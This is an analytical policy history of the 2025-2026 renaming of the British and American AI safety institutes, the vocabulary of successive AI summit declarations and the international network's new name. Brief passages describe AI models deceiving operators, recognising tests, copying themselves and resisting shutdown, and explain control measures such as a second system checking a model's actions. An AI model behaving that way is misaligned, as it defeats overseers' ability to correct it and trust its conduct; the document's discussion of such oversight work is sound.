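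Kyle's speech shows that both were wrong about the remit. He listed research into "how AI could undermine human control" among the institute's main tasks, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. He cited the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, for its warning that risks might come from the models as well as from malicious users. He also said that losing control of advanced systems "must be avoided at all costs". This was stronger language about loss of control than the governments at Bletchley had agreed on, even though Kyle was removing the word "safety" from the institute's name.

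Ministers did retreat on social harms, but it is unclear how far. "Will not focus" suggests that the institute was stopping something, whereas "doesn't centre on" describes a minor subject, and staff could presumably still study bias when it came up in other work. The claim that the priorities had "always" been the same is only partly true. As Meyer pointed out, Sunak had asked the institute to study social harms, and it had invited research grant applications on subjects such as AI systems that reinforce bias in transport or the emergency services.

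Ministers also changed how they described the past. In the press release, they wrote that national security and protection from crime "will become founding principles" of British AI policy "from today". In the later written statement, they wrote that these aims "will continue to be a driving principle", which fits better with the claim that nothing had changed. Tech Brew (2025) noted that the news outlet Politico had also found several shifts in language despite the government's assurance.

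Kyle defended the exclusion of bias by saying that the institute's staff were scientists and "not politicians". He had a point, since what counts as fair treatment is partly a political question, and an unelected testing body may lose trust if it appears to settle it. But a laboratory can measure a gap in a hiring model's results without deciding what a fair society looks like. Treating biological weapons as a more "serious" risk than discrimination is also a political judgement, which ministers had made for the scientists.

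### The agreement with Anthropic

The press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. Kyle and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed it on 13 February. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides would explore how AI could help people find government information and services online. They would also look at scientific research, support for start-ups and the supply chain for advanced AI. The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, and it leaves later purchasing decisions open. Ministers wanted similar agreements with other leading companies.

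In the same document, which does not use the word "safety", Anthropic agreed to continue its research with the institute on "the capabilities and security risks of AI systems". Anthropic's own announcement also used the new vocabulary, referring to "potential security risks" and "secure deployment". The company still used the older word elsewhere. When the ministry later chose it to help build a pilot assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, Anthropic promised a service that "puts safety first".

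The agreement created an awkward relationship between Kyle's ministry and Anthropic. The ministry was responsible for the institute that looked for dangers in Anthropic's models, and it now also hoped the company would improve public services and help the economy grow. A bad test result could embarrass them both. Nothing in the memorandum suggests that Anthropic received gentler treatment. But the institute already depended on companies' cooperation, because it had no power to demand access to their models, and the agreement gave ministers another reason to keep that cooperation friendly.

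### Why ministers changed the name

Ministers said they chose the new name because it described what the institute did and matched what the public expected. They also argued that protection against serious risks would make people more willing to use AI. Outsiders inferred that ministers also wanted to please the US government and make British policy look less cautious.

Good evidence suggests that the new name fitted much of the institute's existing work. Security officials had sat on the advisory board of the taskforce that became the institute, and the institute had tested models for help with weapons and cyberattacks from the beginning. The name fitted work on loss of control less well, and work on discrimination worse still. Nor does the fit explain why ministers changed the name that week. Kyle told the conference that the change brought the institute "into line with what most people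 would expect", but he cited no survey or other evidence.

The case for American influence rests on timing and wording. Kyle spoke three days after Vance, in the same week that Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration. Meyer saw the change as part of a British strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump, and Bloomberg Law presented it as an effort to align British policy with American policy. In Washington, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte was already preparing to reintroduce a bipartisan bill to establish a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, a name without "safety" in it. Britain also had commercial reasons to be careful. The BBC reported that Trump's new tariffs on steel and aluminium would affect British exporters and that the government was trying to stay on good terms with him.

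Kyle promised that the British institute's scientists were "not looking into freedom of speech", although policing speech had never been the institute's job. He was answering the charge of censorship, which came mainly from American conservatives. He also told the conference that American companies had "shown the lead" in taking security risks seriously.

Vance's speech is very unlikely to have caused the change. By 13 February, two days after he spoke, ministers had arranged a joint team with the Home Office and signed a memorandum that used the new name, which suggests that they had planned the change before the speech. They could still have been responding to Trump's election in November or his repeal of Biden's AI order in January. Downing Street's denial doesn't settle the matter, because it was about the Paris declaration and not the institute. But a minister who only wanted to please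 the White House would have had little reason to quote Bengio or call loss of control catastrophic. Tech Brew left the question open, observing that impatience with safety had become fashionable outside Washington "whether because of the Trump administration's cues or not".

Growth is the best documented motive, since ministers put it in the title of the press release. In January they had published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme to spread AI through the economy and build an AI industry, and Kyle opened his speech with it. He said Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and wanted to end a decade of slow growth. Coulter (2025), in *UK drops 'safety' in AI Security Institute rebrand, partners with Anthropic*, noted that Labour had also stepped back from calls to regulate AI since taking office. But Conservative ministers had already used the argument about trust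 and adoption to justify work on safety. That argument explains why a government keen on growth would keep the institute, but not why it would change the name.

The line about supercharging AI suggests that "safety" had come to sound like caution. Kyle may have wanted to show investors that Britain was no longer worried about AI in general, only about particular dangers. The new name did not convince everyone who wanted faster adoption. Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, complained in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) that ministers were "doubling down" on narrow risks. She would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute" that taught organisations how to use AI.

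These motives are compatible. The existing work made "security" a plausible name, the growth agenda gave ministers a reason to drop "safety", and relations with Washington best explain why they made a point of mentioning bias and free speech. How much each motive mattered in private is unknown.

### Objections and replies

The sharpest critics had valued the institute's work on social harms. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Birtwistle objected that the government had "explicitly cut out" bias from the institute's scope and might leave nobody to deal with "a whole range of harms". He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. This warning appealed partly to the government's own aims, since ministers wanted people to trust AI enough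 to use it. UKAuthority, a news site for the public sector, reported that he also connected the change with the refusal to sign in Paris and saw a general move from "safety" towards "national security".

The Dutch scandal only partly supports his argument. The country's tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and its risk-scoring software had counted foreign nationality as a risk factor. Many families fell into debt. But that software was far simpler than the frontier models the British institute examined, so even an institute with a broad remit might not have found such a fault. Birtwistle's objection becomes stronger as public bodies begin to use frontier models for decisions about benefits, jobs and housing.

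Meyer asked the government who would now monitor bias, but had received no answer by the time his article appeared. Kyle gave one in his letter of 24 February to Onwurah. He said his ministry was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce discrimination by AI, and through its work on AI assurance, the checking of AI systems that organisations plan to use. His reply answers the charge that the government had dropped the subject altogether. But the two programmes don't replace what the institute had promised in 2023, because Kyle did not claim that either would test the most capable models for discrimination.

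Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". His argument, quoted in The Independent, was about power as much as fairness. He warned that if the government ignores the data companies use to train their models, it leaves decisions about that data to "the most powerful internet platforms". Critics of "woke AI" had a similar worry but wanted the government to stay out, whereas Dudfield wanted public scrutiny.

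The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, was more worried about the new military partner. Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, took the work with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to frontier AI in defence and national security. She argued that such models could weaken national security, because attackers can exploit their flaws or extract sensitive training data. She welcomed the possibility that the institute would investigate these dangers, but feared that "superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would get military systems approved before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluators with no ties to industry partnerships.

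Her reading went further than the announcement. Kyle had asked the laboratory to help assess what frontier models could do in sensitive areas of science, and had not asked the institute to approve weapons or military software. The press release, however, described the purpose more vaguely, as to "assess the risks posed by frontier AI". Her point about independence did not depend on military use, and the agreement with Anthropic, announced the same day, made it more pressing.

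Some people who worked on the largest risks were much calmer. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that campaigns for AI safeguards, responded before Kyle spoke. In *UK AI Safety Institute eliminates safety from its name*, MacKenzie quoted the group's president, Brad Carson: "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on." Carson thought that safety and security "go hand in hand", since a country cannot be secure if its AI is unsafe. He did not endorse the new name, and he was calm about it only if the institute kept testing whether AI was "safe, secure and beneficial".

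At least one senior researcher stayed after the renaming. Geoffrey Irving had left Google DeepMind in December 2023 to become a research director at the institute. In *Reflections on AISI*, written when he was about to leave for family reasons, he called the job his favourite so far and praised colleagues who were "taking AI seriously".

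## January to July 2025: the United States drops the word safety

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. That ended Biden's requirement that companies report to the government on the training and testing of their largest models. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. According to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*, he objected to "ideological bias" and "engineered social agendas" in AI, told officials to find and remove policies that hindered innovation, and gave them 180 days to write a plan for American leadership.

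Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, noted that revoking Biden's order did not abolish the US AI Safety Institute, which belonged to the Commerce Department. But no law protected the institute. In October 2024, the technology trade association ITI and the AI safeguards campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) had led the signatories of a letter asking Congress to write the institute's work into law by the end of the year. Congress did not act, so the next commerce secretary could keep the institute, rename it or close it.

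### The threat of layoffs

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in early February, a year after her appointment. Under her, the institute had reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let its staff test new models before release (Insurance Journal, 2025). Her former staff were not invited to the Paris summit the following week.

Axios reported on 19 February 2025, in *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff*, that all probationary employees at NIST expected to lose their jobs. Probation usually covers a federal employee's first year, when dismissal is easiest, and nearly everyone at the young AI Safety Institute was still on probation. Biometric Update put the planned cuts at 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half of the staff who ran the CHIPS Act's semiconductor subsidy programme.

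People who wanted to save the institute chose arguments that a Republican administration might accept. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for rules on advanced AI, told Meyer that the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the cuts "a gift to China". Kamala Harris had made discrimination central to her definition of AI safety when she announced the institute, but neither man mentioned it in the remarks Meyer quoted.

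The cuts turned out much smaller. NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees on 3 March, and Axios (2025) reported that 42 of them came from the CHIPS offices and that none were technical staff. By then the government's personnel office had changed its instructions after a federal judge intervened. *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025), a Foundation for American Innovation blog post of 6 March, said that mass dismissals would have been "an existential threat" to the institute but "did not come to fruition".

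Nobody outside the administration knew whether officials had targeted the institute because of its subject or had gone after the employees who were easiest to fire. The outcome favours the second explanation. The word "safety" was nonetheless a liability by then. A former senior Commerce official told Axios (2025) that being "allergic" to "safety" might do no harm at first, but that losing sight of what the most powerful models could do would be dangerous later.

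### Letters in the language of standards

At his confirmation hearing in late January, Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, had spoken of AI policy in terms of "standards," which gave the institute's defenders a better word than "safety." He praised NIST's scientists and wanted AI policy to copy the "light-touch model" of cybersecurity, in which the government helps write standards that companies adopt voluntarily. Five groups that described safe AI as a priority then endorsed his nomination, citing his support for standard-setting at NIST (Axios, 2025). They included ARI, the Center for AI Policy and the Future of Life Institute, known for its 2023 call to pause the training of the largest models.

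Two letters followed in March. On the 6th, ARI and the AI Innovators Alliance (2025), a group of start-up founders and investors, wrote to Lutnick and to David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI. The signatories defended the AI Safety Institute by name but made their case under the heading "Leadership on AI Standards". They argued that if the United States did not develop ways to measure advanced models, the European Union or China would write the rules, and foreign companies would gain an advantage.

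The second letter, i2Coalition's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025), went further. Its signatories included large trade associations such as TechNet, as well as ARI and the Center for AI Policy. It warned Lutnick against "downsizing NIST", noted that NIST's AI work had begun in Trump's first term, and accepted "the need to shift priorities toward a security-focused approach". It did not name the AI Safety Institute or use the word "safety".

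Two groups concerned with the most serious risks from AI signed a letter defending the work without using its name, three months before the government removed that name. They may have left it out so that trade associations would sign too, or because they thought Lutnick would read the letter more sympathetically. But in May, a coalition letter published by Public Knowledge (2025), a consumer advocacy group, still asked Congress for money for "the U.S. AI Safety Institute".

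The letters may have helped the institute survive, but Lutnick had praised NIST's AI work before he received any of them. Before Trump returned to office, some members of Congress had already tried to settle the matter with a name that left out "safety". Jay Obernolte proposed a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability in the previous Congress.

### Three terms disappear from a research agreement

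The first documented change of wording came in March, in the cooperative agreement that members of the institute's research consortium signed with NIST. The consortium had more than 280 members, including companies and universities. Wired reported that NIST had sent them a new version without the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) reports that NIST had removed the terms from the skills it expected of members, while Biometric Update described them as objectives. The second account implies a more serious change, because objectives determine what a project is for rather than whom it recruits.

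The earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to check whether models discriminated by, for example, gender, race, age or wealth. The new one told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". "Human flourishing" had also appeared in the 2024 Republican platform, which suggests that the wording came from politicians rather than a technical review.

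Smith, who studies responsible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that bias is a measurable fault. She and her colleagues had tested ChatGPT on ten varieties of English. Its replies to varieties other than standard American and British English showed 9 percent lower comprehension and 25 percent more demeaning content. A public benefits office that used such a chatbot would serve some citizens worse than others, regardless of politics. Her evidence shows that "fairness" covered experiments that other laboratories could repeat, which are a standards agency's ordinary work, but it doesn't settle which differences matter or who should correct them.

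Conservatives objected to work on bias and misinformation, but researchers also used "AI safety" for work on deception and loss of control, which had little to do with that complaint. When NIST deleted the term from the agreement along with the two terms about fairness and responsibility, it removed the name of a field that included people who had never studied discrimination.

### Lutnick's statement, task by task

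Lutnick announced the new Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, on 3 June. Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that at a gala that evening he called it "a standards place" where people would go voluntarily. The centre stayed inside NIST. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

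Lutnick made the centre "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. Biden had already given the institute the same role in an October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, which designated it industry's "primary port of contact", according to a White House fact sheet kept by the American Presidency Project. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, saw Lutnick's designation as a departure from an institute that was supposed to work with universities and civil society too. This objection is stronger as a point about who was left out, since Lutnick mentioned companies, evaluators and federal agencies but no universities or civil society groups.

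The centre was also to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of abilities that might threaten national security. This too continued Biden's policy. The law firm Covington (2024) summarised his memorandum as calling for voluntary, unclassified safety tests before a model's release, and NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* promised access to major models before and after release. Lutnick kept the tests but did not say when they should take place. Timing matters most for models that anyone can download, because a developer cannot recall the copies if testers find a danger after release.

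For these tests he told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The old institute had announced a taskforce on much the same dangers in November 2024, but the word "demonstrable" was new, and it favours some risks over others. A tester can demonstrate a cyber risk by having a model break into a practice network. Loss of control is harder to demonstrate because the evidence comes mostly from laboratories, and a sceptic can always reply that the researchers produced the behaviour. The words "such as" meant that staff could still study other risks.

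Two of the six tasks concerned foreign AI. The centre was to compare American systems with those of adversaries, track the use of foreign models and follow the international competition. It was also to examine adversaries' systems for foreign influence and "backdoors", hidden features that let an outsider change how a system behaves. Lutnick also wanted the centre to find vulnerabilities in American systems, but he mentioned "covert, malicious behavior" only in connection with adversaries, although an American model that concealed its aims from its developers would also be acting covertly.

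The centre's other domestic duties were familiar. It would write security guidelines for AI systems, help industry develop voluntary standards, and work on evaluations with the departments of defence, energy and homeland security and with the intelligence agencies.

The last task had no obvious precedent. Lutnick told the centre to represent American interests abroad, "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and secure American "dominance" of international AI standards. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* identified this as a new international focus. Seven months earlier, the institute had joined other governments' testers in San Francisco to agree on shared methods. Lobbying against those governments' laws could interfere with testing. If the centre found a serious fault in an American model, European regulators could cite the finding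 to justify rules that the centre was supposed to oppose.

### "Under the guise of national security"

In his most quoted sentence, Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He added that innovators would no longer be limited "by these standards". In the next sentence, he promised that the centre would keep AI systems "secure to our national security standards".

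Lutnick's complaint about regulation makes sense if he meant Biden's order. The order based its reporting rules on the Defense Production Act, and an opponent could fairly call that regulation through a security law. His complaint about censorship fits the record less well, because Biden's officials had justified their work on bias and misinformation mainly by appealing to civil rights and public trust. Trump had revoked the order more than four months before Lutnick's statement, so the statement did not free companies from any requirement still in force.

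Lutnick could believe that Biden had abused the language of national security and still want the government to test for biological weapons, but he gave no rule for telling a genuine security measure from a pretext. Nearly every task he listed depended on a security argument, including the search for foreign influence in AI systems, which requires officials to judge political content. Carvão (2025), a former IBM executive at the Harvard Kennedy School, called Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory" because he would hold companies to national security standards while promising that those standards would not limit them.

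One possible explanation is that Lutnick wanted to show conservatives who associated the old institute with censorship that it was gone, while assuring national security officials that the testing would continue.

### What the AI Action Plan added

On 23 July the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump had ordered in January. Its main staff writer was Dean Ball, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him. Ball opposed most AI regulation but said he still had concerns about where the technology would lead. In the plan's introduction, three senior officials described AI as a "race to achieve global dominance", but also promised to prevent misuse and theft of the technology and to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks".

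The plan gave the centre many more duties than Lutnick had listed, most of them shared with other agencies.

| Area | The centre's task | Who leads or takes part |
|---|---|---|
| American models | Test for cyber risks and for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons | The centre leads, with developers and expert agencies |
| Foreign models | Look for backdoors and foreign influence, and check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points | The centre leads, partly with national security agencies |
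| Foreign projects | Help to gather and share intelligence on frontier AI abroad | Intelligence agencies, the Energy Department, the White House |
| Research | Help to advance interpretability, control and robustness | DARPA leads, with the National Science Foundation |
| Company security | Help developers protect their work from hackers and insiders | Defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
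| Guidance | Publish advice on evaluations for federal agencies and hold meetings at least twice a year | NIST |
| Incidents | Bring AI into the standards that emergency response teams use | NIST, with the AI and cybersecurity industries |
| Data centres | Help to write standards for high-security sites | Defence and intelligence agencies, NIST |

The White House also wanted the centre and other agencies to recruit leading AI researchers. Groups worried about dangerous AI were pleased. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) singled out the evaluations of frontier models for praise but warned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. In *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the institute's Peter Wildeford welcomed the government's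 attention to "AI security and reliability".

The White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from its AI Risk Management Framework, which many companies had used as the basis for their internal rules. In February 2026, trade groups for technology, banking, cars and cable were still asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to leave the framework alone, Axios reported in *Industry urges Lutnick to keep AI risk framework* (2026).

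### Is loss of control there under other words?

The plan does not mention loss of control, and its only reference to a model's "alignment" is about agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. But a short section on "interpretability, control, and robustness" covers much of the research wanted by people who worry about loss of control.

Interpretability is the study of how a model produces its answers internally. A researcher might use it to find out whether a model that behaves well in a test has recognised that it is being tested. Safety researchers use "control" to mean arrangements that prevent serious harm even if the model is working against its operators, such as having a second system check its actions. Robustness means that a model keeps behaving as intended when given misleading or hostile inputs. The White House conceded in its plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025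 AI Action Plan* (2025), that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, and that this makes its behaviour hard to predict.

The stated reason for the research was military usefulness. According to the plan, unpredictable models are hard to use in defence "or other applications where lives are at stake", so breakthroughs would let the United States use AI more fully. A safety researcher could accept that argument and the research money that came with it. In a commentary, Americans for Responsible Innovation said the call for investment in these three subjects was "at the heart" of the plan.

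The purpose of the work still affects when it is finished. Engineers who only want a reliable model for planning military supply routes can stop when it plans well under all the conditions they expect. But if they fear that the model might pursue aims of its own, good performance under observation is not enough. The White House did not define "control", so an agency could fund either kind of work.

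The plan reflected the same priorities in its tests of American models as in its choice of research. For the tests, the White House named cyberattacks, weapons and "novel security vulnerabilities", but not deception, self-copying or resistance to shutdown. The plan therefore supported research that could help people keep control of AI, but did not ask the centre to test how close current models were to escaping that control. Its promise to watch for unforeseen risks gave officials a reason to request such tests later.

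### Continuity or a change of priorities

ARI approved of Lutnick's announcement. In MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Carson described "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties, industry and the public. He saw that mission as evaluating models and their security risks, foreign and domestic. Trade associations reacted similarly. CIO Dive reported that the Information Technology Industry Council welcomed the emphasis on voluntary testing.

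The tasks the centre inherited from the Biden administration support Carson's positive view of the change. It remained industry's contact, kept its responsibility for voluntary agreements and unclassified tests, and went on working with the national security agencies on weapons and cyberattacks. The Action Plan strengthened his case by giving the centre a part in research on control and interpretability. Carson also had reasons to sound positive, because ARI had spent months asking the administration to save this work and needed good relations with Lutnick to influence what came next. But he did not treat the new name as enough, and told lawmakers to make sure the centre had sufficient resources and authority.

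The day after the announcement, Carvão described a move "from safety to secure innovation". A month later, *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) developed the argument, contrasting an institute devoted to long-term risk and public accountability with a centre devoted to speed and competitiveness. It noted that OpenAI had asked in March for the institute to become a single "front door" to the government. It also argued that a focus on security has the advantage of being measurable but may be too narrow to cover long-term and catastrophic risks.

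The duty to oppose foreign regulation is the best evidence for Carvão's reading, followed by the comparisons with rival countries and the instruction to "enhance" American innovation. The March agreement and the changes to NIST's risk framework also support it. The role as industry's contact doesn't support this reading because it began under Biden, although OpenAI may have hoped to expand that role.

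Carvão and his co-authors also analysed the 10,068 public comments on the forthcoming plan. They found that 41 percent of large technology companies' submissions favoured faster development with few restraints, while almost 94 percent of civil society respondents stressed the public interest, responsible AI and safety. They concluded that the renaming ignored civil society. The figures are good evidence of what organised groups wanted, but weaker evidence of what "the public" wanted, because respondents chose to write in.

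Carson and Carvão disagree more about what the institute was for than about the facts. If it was mainly for testing models for dangerous abilities, most of it survived. But if it was mainly meant to provide an independent public judgement about whether AI was safe enough, the new centre was a different kind of body, because it now had to promote the industry whose products it tested. The evidence of July 2025 supports Carson on the testing and Carvão on the centre's purpose.

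Some of the change began before the Trump administration. Oduro attended NIST's first workshop for the institute in November 2023 and asked for civil society's concerns to shape every working group. She writes that NIST instead turned the planned group on "Society and Technology" into one on "Safety & Security". In her account, work on security had been displacing work on discrimination since the institute's first weeks.

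### Why "standards" and "innovation" and not "security"

Britain had replaced "safety" with "security", a word for the threats it wanted to study. The United States chose "standards", a method, and "innovation", an economic goal, even though nearly all of the centre's tasks involve national security. Someone who knew only the two names would probably expect the British body to test for biological weapons and the American one to write technical manuals.

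"Standards" suited the centre's home in NIST and Lutnick's wish for influence without regulation. "Innovation" addressed the complaint in the Republican platform that Biden's order had hindered innovation. Lutnick did not explain the choice, but he may have avoided "security" because he was accusing his predecessors of misusing the word, or because the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security already had a stronger claim to it.

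The administration dropped the work on discrimination for political reasons. A centre guided only by the word "standards" in its name would have kept that work. The administration also kept political content within the centre's remit by asking it to test Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. Peter Kyle had told the British institute to stay out of such questions.

The two governments differed most over loss of control. Kyle had told his Munich audience that it would be catastrophic. Lutnick did not raise the subject, and the White House recommended related research without naming the danger. A British researcher who wanted to study deceptive models could therefore quote Kyle, while an American colleague had to rely on the words "control" and "unforeseen risks".

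## 2025 and early 2026: the new vocabulary spreads

The hosts of the international AI summits dropped the word "safety" before either Britain or the United States did, and the network that links national testing bodies followed in December 2025. But most of the other institutes kept their names, and lawmakers kept regulating the gravest risks under various titles.

### Four summits, four names

In their declaration, the governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 looked ahead to "future international AI Safety Summits", but no later summit had that name. The next was called the AI Seoul Summit, and then France chose "Action" and India chose "Impact". France had settled on its name by May 2024, when the leaders in Seoul wrote that they looked forward to the "AI Action Summit". Donald Trump won his second term six months later, so his administration cannot have caused that change.

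*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a critical study of how AI's leaders talk, treats Seoul as an early sign of the move away from safety, because innovation joined the agenda there. It did, but the Seoul texts are also the most specific of the series about severe risks. In a statement reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union wrote that models might help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons. They also warned of models that evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They planned to identify thresholds, the points at which a risk would be severe unless developers took precautions, and hoped to have proposals ready for the French summit. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025),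 a history of British AI regulation, companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI made voluntary commitments at the same meeting to write frameworks for keeping the risks of their systems tolerable.

The Paris declaration of February 2025 contains no thresholds and names only the risk to information integrity, although its signatories noted the companies' commitments. According to an opinion piece in the Deccan Herald, *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, the declaration is 799 words long and contains more about economic opportunity than about safety.

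A year later in New Delhi, governments went further in the same direction. In the "Secure and Trusted AI" paragraph of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, the endorsers call for a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" and recognise the importance of voluntary measures led by industry. They don't mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. As CEPA's *AI Summitry Growth Beats Safety* pointed out, the words "risk" and "safety" do not occur at all.

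The table counts both words in each summit's main declaration. The counts include plurals, compounds such as "risk-based", and the names of events and institutions.

| Summit | "Safety" | "Risk" | Severe risks named |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 12 | 18 | Deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control, with possible "catastrophic" harm |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | 8 | 4 | None by the leaders; weapons, deception and self-copying in the ministers' separate statement |
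| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | 4 | 1 | None |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | 0 | 0 | None |

One explanation is that a text gets vaguer as more governments have to accept it. The embassy's list of endorsers has 87 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, as well as the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. CEPA argues that the organisers won such broad support by setting no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. But the United States and China had both accepted the warning of catastrophic harm at Bletchley, so the number of signatures cannot be the whole explanation. The hosts' aims had also changed. Nolan (2026) noted in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that India's summit was the first of the series in the Global South. Its main themes were access to computing, skills and growth. Brookings,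 in *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, called it more of a trade show than a policy conference.

Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi declaration is hard to reconcile with its position in Paris, where ministers refused to sign partly because the text did too little on national security. The declaration has only a vague paragraph on security and does not mention national security. The United States also refused to sign in Paris and then endorsed the one in New Delhi.

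Academic studies of official vocabulary do not yet establish how far the change went. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares American, European and Chinese texts on AI using semantic network analysis, which maps the connections between words and measures how central each one is. In the Chinese texts, *ānquán*, which the study translates as "safety", occurs 196 times and "innovation" 25 times. *Ānquán* connects directly to about 29 percent of the other terms in the network, more than "artificial intelligence" does. But *ānquán* also means "security", so a Chinese ministry could shift its emphasis from safety to security, as Britain did, while using the same word. The study also compares governments rather than years, so it cannot show whether anyone's language changed after the two institutes were renamed.

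### The network of institutes takes a new name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego in early December 2025, a year after its launch, and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the change to the network's "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of testing to keep pace with the technology. It used the word "safety" only in the old name. The network's founding document (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) had described its members as technical organisations "that aim to advance AI safety".

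Britain had pushed for the change. Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*, reported "UK-led calls to move away" from the old label. Kim Myuhng-joo, the director of South Korea's institute, confirmed the new name to Yoo and said it was mainly meant to realign the network's priorities with rapid changes in AI. In an earlier interview with the regulatory news service MLex, he said the leading institutes were turning from "hypothetical threats" to the security risks of malicious use. His account suggests a narrower agenda, whereas the British press release announces only a sharper focus on method.

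A new name also made practical sense. By then neither the British nor the American member was called a safety institute, and the European Union had always taken part through its AI Office. All ten members did "measurement" and "evaluation". But these words, like "standards", name a method rather than an aim, so the new name would fit a network that measured how well models deceive their operators or one that measured how well they translate.

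The United States had launched the network, and Britain now became its coordinator. Six months earlier, Kim had told MLex that the American institute's new name, with "Center" in it, showed an intention to remain at the centre of the network. All ten members stayed in the network. They later met in Seoul and published a document on good practice in testing, which UK AISI presented in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. The network's new name has been slow to catch on, and in July 2026 the website of the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute still used the old one.

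### The countries that kept "safety"

Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India kept the word "safety" in the names of their institutes. India announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025 and kept the name while hosting a summit whose declaration avoided the word. Australia announced a new AI Safety Institute in November 2025, nine months after Britain dropped the name.

Canada's stated reason was public trust. In a briefing note for its minister, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2025) wrote that ensuring safety was "critical to building public trust in AI systems". British ministers had used the same argument under both of their institute's names, so the argument does little to explain the choice of word. The Canadian institute's remit includes systems that may "hinder human oversight", a risk close to loss of control.

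South Korea's AI Basic Act, as published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), has an article titled "AI Safety Institute", so renaming the institute would presumably require parliament to change the law. The American institute's name had no such legal protection when Howard Lutnick changed it.

Institutes that kept "safety" in their names also worked on security. South Korea's institute, Korea AISI, reported hosting American officials in January 2026 for four days of talks on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its name contains the Korean word for safety (*anjeon*), but it used the separate word for national security (*anbo*) to describe the problems the visitors discussed. An overview by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) lists the defence ministry and the national police among the 12 ministries and agencies that take part, and the institute has a security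 team.

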